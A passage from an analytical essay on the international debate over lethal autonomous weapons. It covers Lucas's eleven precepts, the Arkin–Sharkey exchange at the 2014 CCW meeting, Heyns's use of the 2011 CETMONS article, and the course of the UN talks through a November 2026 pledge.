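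Lucas also credited Marchant and the others with arguing for soft law in place of "unenforceable treaties", though they had recommended it as a first step. They had listed several weaknesses of treaties, but they had also written that a code of conduct would probably not be enough, and that it could be a starting point for an eventual treaty.

### The eleven precepts

In place of a ban, Lucas offered eleven precepts for people who develop and use unmanned systems:

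1. A lawful and morally justified mission remains so if a machine replaces a person, unless the weapon is already illegal, causes unnecessary suffering or is evil in itself.
2. A country owes its own troops and security agents every possible reduction in risk.
3. It owes its enemies no such protection and need not give them a fair fight.
4. Its forces must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
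5. A machine may replace people if it passes the Arkin test.
6. No machine may decide to attack without human oversight, and people remain accountable for the attack.
7. Developers must follow the first five precepts and test their systems rigorously. If they do so in good faith, their work is lawful and morally justified.
8. When a system malfunctions despite due care, product liability law should provide full compensation.
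9. Developers who wilfully ignore the precepts or falsify tests should face prosecution, including for war crimes.
10. Testers must set the benchmarks for human performance in advance.
11. Everyone who develops, buys or uses such systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts.

Lucas presented the list as an emerging consensus, but ICRAC and Human Rights Watch did not accept the fifth precept. Some of their objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the machines obeyed the law as well as soldiers do. The eighth precept relies on the kind of lawsuit that Human Rights Watch had already argued most victims could not bring.

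Goose and Lucas came closer to agreement on the sixth precept. Goose wanted a person to be "meaningfully involved" in every decision to fire, and Lucas required human oversight. How far they agreed depends on what counts as oversight. Human Rights Watch reported that operators of the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, might have only half a second to override it. Lucas did not say whether half a second would be enough.

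Some of the precepts also go well beyond soft law. Lucas wanted trials at the International Criminal Court, and he accepted the death penalty where national law allowed it. A voluntary code can't create such punishments, so states would have to write at least some of his precepts into law. His objection to a ban would then apply to those precepts too, since governments that ignore international law could also ignore them.

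### Enforcement and timing

The campaigners in London had a reasonable answer to the claim that existing law was enough. Wareham recorded their argument that a dedicated treaty would strengthen enforcement, stigmatize the weapons, and cover their development and production as well as their use. The stigma might influence even countries that refused to sign.

They had less to offer on verification. One worry was that a country could install the forbidden software at the last minute. Participants in the workshop on opposition to the ban replied that there would be ways to check and that other treaties provided many models, but the workshop's published summary included no examples. "How to verify a ban" was still on the conference's list of subjects for research.

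The landmine precedent was also less encouraging than Williams made it sound. When the CETMONS group wrote its article, 37 countries were still outside the landmine treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. Brian Wood of Amnesty International pointed out to the conference that dozens of countries had made landmines but only a few were developing robotic weapons, and he named these three along with Israel and South Korea. Supporters of a ban would need to persuade them that it was the safest way to protect themselves.

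The campaigners' argument about timing resembled Collingridge's dilemma. They wanted to act before governments had spent too much money on autonomous weapons, and built too many plans around them, to be willing to give them up. Goose's model was the protocol on blinding lasers, which showed that states could ban a weapon before it had caused widespread harm. But that protocol allows development, which the Campaign wanted to ban. A laser designed to blind people is also easier to define than autonomy, which may be one setting on an otherwise lawful weapon. The campaigners expected to settle their definition at the end of treaty negotiations.

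Lucas's objection that a ban was premature is strongest if future machines might protect civilians better than soldiers do. The legal workshop answered that it was better to take precautions than to wait and see. Asaro's workshop preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to end someone's life violates that person's rights, however well the machine performs. This argument doesn't depend on forecasts about technology, but it means accepting that a ban could lead to some civilian deaths if the machines turned out to be better. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will find that difficult.

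### Between the camps

Wendell Wallach, the Yale ethicist who had signed the Berlin statement, proposed in January 2013 that lethal autonomous weapons be classed as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Lucas reported that this would put them in the same category as rape and biological weapons. If states accepted the proposal, Lucas's first precept would no longer protect missions that used these weapons.

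Lucas did not find the comparison convincing. He also objected that Wallach relied on the "largely discredited" argument that machines cannot be held accountable. Yet Lucas himself had written that they could not be. He and Wallach actually disagreed over whether it is enough to hold the people behind the machine responsible.

Arkin was more open to restrictions than Lucas. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called an outright ban premature and said it seemed unenforceable. He compared it to Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. But he supported a call by Christof Heyns, the UN investigator on unlawful killings, for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He also wrote that he was "not averse" to a ban, although the rest of his argument makes clear that he preferred a moratorium.

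Ronald Arkin thought Human Rights Watch was inconsistent, because it had argued that armies had a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities. If research showed that robots could also spare civilians, he saw the same duty to use them. The comparison works if only the number of civilian deaths matters, but a person still chooses the target of a precision-guided bomb, while an autonomous weapon can choose its own.

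A moratorium would share some of a ban's practical problems, since other countries would still have to check whether a weapon's autonomous mode was switched on. It would be easier for governments to accept, because they could continue their research and keep the option of using the weapons later. But it would not satisfy the Campaign, which wanted to stop development. Arkin's position was close to the limited moratorium on deployment that the CETMONS group had listed in 2011.

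CETMONS itself is not known to have taken a position on the Campaign, which formed the year after the joint article appeared.

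## The first UN talks and the evidence of influence

Governments first debated autonomous weapons together on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns presented his call for a moratorium to the UN Human Rights Council. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2014) counted 20 countries that responded. Six of them, including the United States and Britain, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, lobbied to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where 16 countries then backed talks in the CCW. In November 2013 the CCW's members, who decide by consensus, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts.

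The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is unrelated to ICRAC, held its own expert meeting first, on 26–28 March 2014, with 21 states and 13 independent experts. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The summary, ICRC (2014), therefore lists the states but doesn't show whether Arkin attended.

Someone made an argument like Arkin's, that there may be a duty to develop technology that reduces harm to civilians. Others replied that remotely controlled weapons could provide many of the same advantages. This is a good reply to Arkin, because a person controlling a robot from far away has no more need to shoot first than an autonomous robot does.

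### Arkin against Sharkey

The first CCW meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 in Geneva, and 87 countries took part. Of the 18 experts who gave presentations, Arkin was the only one who had signed the 2011 CETMONS article. Two of the experts, Sharkey and Asaro, were from ICRAC. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots brought a delegation of 40.

Arkin and Sharkey debated on the first day, after 30 countries had made statements and two other experts had explained what autonomy means, though Siegel (2014) wrote in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* that the meeting opened with them.

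Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that scientists had a responsibility to look for technology that would make war less inhumane. He thought a ban was premature, but said that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. He again supported a moratorium that would last until states had agreed on what they were regulating and had found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

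Sharkey answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants, and that judging proportionality required an experienced commander. Arkin imagined one country using autonomous weapons in limited circumstances, but Sharkey expected many countries to acquire them and warned that nobody could predict how rival machines would interact. The ethical governor would not prevent this problem, because two robots that both obey the law could still start or escalate a fight that neither government wanted.

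Neither man wanted anyone to deploy the weapons at that point. They disagreed about whether states should leave open the possibility of using them later.

The delegates were silent for a while when the chair invited questions. Then Jody Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking for himself, worried that designers were looking for even more lethal ways of killing. Sierra Leone's delegate asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about a machine that could take human life.

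At a lunchtime event, the political scientist Charli Carpenter presented a poll of 1,000 Americans, of whom 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* records that people with links to the military were more strongly opposed than the general public. Moshkina and Arkin had found the reverse in their own survey. Their respondents were volunteers, which may explain some of the difference.

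### How each side judged the meeting

The five states that called for a ban were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. No country said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, although Israel and the Czech Republic discussed why such weapons might be desirable. American officials called talk of a ban "premature", according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*.

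The Campaign saw the support for "meaningful human control" over targeting and attacks as the main achievement. Wareham described this as the primary point of common ground and was pleased that the chair's report listed a pre-emptive ban among the possible next steps. Arkin was more guarded, telling the Arms Control Association that countries were beginning to develop a shared understanding but that there was "a long way to go" on definitions, including that of meaningful human control.

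Both had a point. At the second meeting, in April 2015, many governments liked the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but had not agreed on what it required. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) records that 18 of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in the idea. But France called the phrase "too vague", India said its doubts had deepened, and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused".

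### Patrick Lin in 2015

Patrick Lin did address the 2015 meeting, as one of 30 expert speakers. He was again the only speaker among the eleven people who wrote the CETMONS article. He spoke on the Thursday, in a session with Heyns and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. The biography attached to his testimony doesn't mention CETMONS, and he said that his remarks were his alone.

In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) examined the claim that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Critics gave three reasons: nobody is accountable for the death, the victims have no remedy, and a machine can't respect the person it kills. Lin suggested that states might deal with accountability by naming a responsible person in advance, even if this was unfair to that person. Victims would then have somebody to claim against.

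He found the question of respect harder. He said that soldiers rarely think about an enemy's hopes and fears before they fire, and that nobody expects a guided missile or a dog to do so. The missile is a poor comparison because a person has chosen its target. The dog is a better one, but armies don't generally let dogs decide whom to kill.

Lin also gave the critics a possible argument. In 2006, German judges struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and their lives as numbers. Lin said one could perhaps make a similar argument about a computer, which represents everyone as numbers. He thought the parallel was imperfect, because autonomous weapons are not about sacrificing innocent people.

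Lin concluded that arguments from dignity needed more work before they could support a ban or a moratorium, and that without that work they were little more than a "yuck" factor. This was a milder position than Lucas's. Lin accepted that if the arguments succeeded, they would outlast objections to the technology, which engineers might eventually overcome. In the discussion afterwards, Canada asked about the dignity of people whose lives the weapons could save.

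Four of the five states repeated their call for a ban at this meeting. The fifth, Egypt, was absent. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined the call. Only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

After a third informal meeting in 2016, the CCW's members set up a formal expert group, which first met on 13–17 November 2017, according to Lawfare. For that meeting, the United States submitted *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework". By July 2018, Human Rights Watch had counted 26 states in favour of a ban.

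### Arkin's 2017 paper

The UN's disarmament office published a paper by Arkin in the same month as the expert group's first meeting. It is a chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection of perspectives on autonomous weapons, and reprints parts of his 2009 book. His reasons for thinking that robots might behave better than soldiers had hardly changed since then.

The new material mostly covered other uses of the idea. Arkin's laboratory had adapted the governor, using rules from occupational therapy manuals, for a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start to go wrong. Arkin also described British work on proving mathematically that a drone will choose the most ethical plan available, and underwater vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School that check a mission against ethical constraints while carrying it out. Lucas had co-written a 2013 paper on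 those vehicles with "Run-time Ethics Checking" in its title. That year he also wrote that unmanned systems did not need to be ethical, though the checks were for the kind of compliance he did want.

Arkin had become more cautious about timing. In 2010 he had been "convinced" that robots could do better than soldiers, but in 2017 he wrote that they "may be able to", that the field was still in the very early stages of basic research, and that use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". He took no position on a ban and did not mention the moratorium he had supported in Geneva three years earlier. He may have changed his mind about it or thought it was outside the scope of a technical chapter.

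### What Heyns took from CETMONS

The clearest evidence that anyone at the UN used the consortium's joint work is the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which cites the 2011 article in seven of its 92 footnotes. Heyns used the article for the claim that robots might obey the law better than people do, and for a proposal to record every lethal attack and review the footage afterwards.

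Heyns also borrowed the article's list of six activities that a treaty could restrict, and cited the article as his source. His soft-law options, from codes of conduct to framework conventions, came from the article too.

The article's influence on the vocabulary is less certain. Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, which is very close to the article's "lethal autonomous robots". But he credited his definition to the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch and did not say where he had found the name. He had also read Arkin, citing him in six notes, and could have taken the name from him. The name didn't last, because the CCW chose "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

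Heyns did not adopt the consortium members' conclusions. The 2011 article had listed a limited moratorium on deployment as one possibility. Heyns asked every state to stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons until there was an international framework. He also rejected the thinking behind the Arkin test. He wrote that soldiers can behave worse than the law requires but can also behave better, and that a machine built only to meet the legal minimum would never show mercy. He cited Asaro and the CETMONS article in seven notes each.

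Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, credits Heyns's report with triggering the international debate. If that is right, the CETMONS article had a small part in starting it. But the idea can't have originated with the article, because Heyns's predecessor had called for a UN expert group on robotic weapons in 2010, the year before the article appeared.

### The American argument about civilian lives

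During the ethics session in 2014, the American delegation asked how the moral calculation would change if autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Wareham called this "Arkin's question". She was summarising from notes, so the delegate may not have mentioned Arkin by name. Still, Arkin had debated Sharkey the day before, and the American question is the closest thing to a direct sign that he influenced a government.

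The Americans developed the argument fully in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a working paper for the CCW. It lists five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves.
- Software can help commanders notice civilians.
- Planners can predict an attack's effects more accurately.
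- Weapons can identify, track and hit targets more precisely.
- Robots can reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence.

None of the paper's 14 footnotes cites Arkin. They refer mostly to manufacturers, military documents and news articles, and in one case to Wikipedia.

Two of the five points do resemble Arkin's work. The Americans argued that sending robots ahead of a patrol would let troops "exercise tactical patience", much as Arkin had argued that a robot could risk waiting. They also wanted software to help choose the weapon, aim point and angle of attack that would do least harm, which is close to the governor's search for a release position. But the Pentagon evidently had this second idea without him, since one of the news articles the Americans cited, on software the military was using to cut civilian casualties, dates from 2003, four years before Arkin's first technical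 report on the governor.

The paper doesn't discuss war crimes or the effects of anger and fear on soldiers, which are central to Arkin's case. Many of its examples are also about precision more than autonomy. American pilots bombed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down. This shows the value of accurate bombs, but people had chosen the bridge as the target, so it is little evidence on whether a machine should pick its own targets.

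The paper contains a partial answer to Jody Williams. Army engineers had worked on a .50 calibre bullet that would fall apart after a certain distance, so that a missed shot would be less likely to hit a bystander.

The United States ended by urging other countries to encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. American diplomats repeated the five points in the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). By then the CCW talks had their own guiding principles, and in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the diplomats said that principle (h) recognised that the technology could help armies comply with the law of war. The humanitarian argument had therefore entered the UN talks, regardless of who deserves the credit.

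### Other people with the same argument

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors outside CETMONS, had made a similar case by 2012 in their article "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers". Heyns cited them alongside Arkin for the view that the technology could make war more humane. They had also answered the fear that robots would make war too easy by arguing that the same complaint would apply to drones and precision air strikes. Heyns discussed this reply but was unconvinced. He thought fighting in which only one side faces any danger is hardly war at all.

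Waxman spoke in Geneva the day after Arkin. He told the delegates that a ban was unnecessary and inappropriate, and that autonomous weapons might reduce mistakes and the effects of emotion. He had been an official in the George W. Bush administration, so the American government could have heard this argument without Arkin. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva pointed out in the same session that computers don't commit rape. Israel argued the next day that the weapons might comply better with the law because they would be unemotional. Because others made much the same argument, it is impossible to isolate Arkin's contribution.

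The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 raises a similar problem. It requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it bans developing or fielding some of them without special approval. Heyns praised it as a form of moratorium. The directive is dated 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which is too soon for the report to have caused it. Jared Silberman, a Navy lawyer, had co-written the CETMONS article, but no known document links any part of the directive to the consortium.

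In *Lost Causes* (2014), Carpenter argued that a few central organisations largely determine which causes other campaigners take up, and that killer robots became a mainstream cause after Human Rights Watch adopted the issue. CCW states agreed to hold talks within a year of *Losing Humanity*, which fits her explanation. Her account calls for some caution, however, because she attended the 2014 meeting as part of the delegation from Article 36, a British group that promoted meaningful human control. Lucas's use of the 2011 article to support soft law calls for even more caution, because he co-wrote it.

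### Which options states took up

By the end of 2017, states had followed some of the paths in the 2011 article and ignored others.

| Option in the 2011 article | What had happened by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Regular talks between officials | Three informal CCW meetings, then a formal expert group |
| Sharing information | Germany and Sweden supported it in 2015, but China, India and Russia called a focus on transparency premature |
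| Limited moratorium on deployment | No international moratorium |
| Code of conduct | No agreement in the CCW |
| Framework convention with later additions | The CCW already had this structure, but states added no protocol on autonomous weapons |
| Treaty restrictions | None specific to autonomous weapons |

This looks like a modest success for the consortium's preference for talking first. But the Campaign had also asked for a formal expert group, as a step towards a ban, and governments that wanted neither a ban nor a code could accept more meetings. The article described fairly well what states were likely to do, but that does not show that it influenced them.

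After nine more years of talks, states pledged in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

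Supporters of binding rules got a short timetable but no promise of a treaty. States still have to decide whether the text will be legally binding, a question the CETMONS group also left open in 2011.
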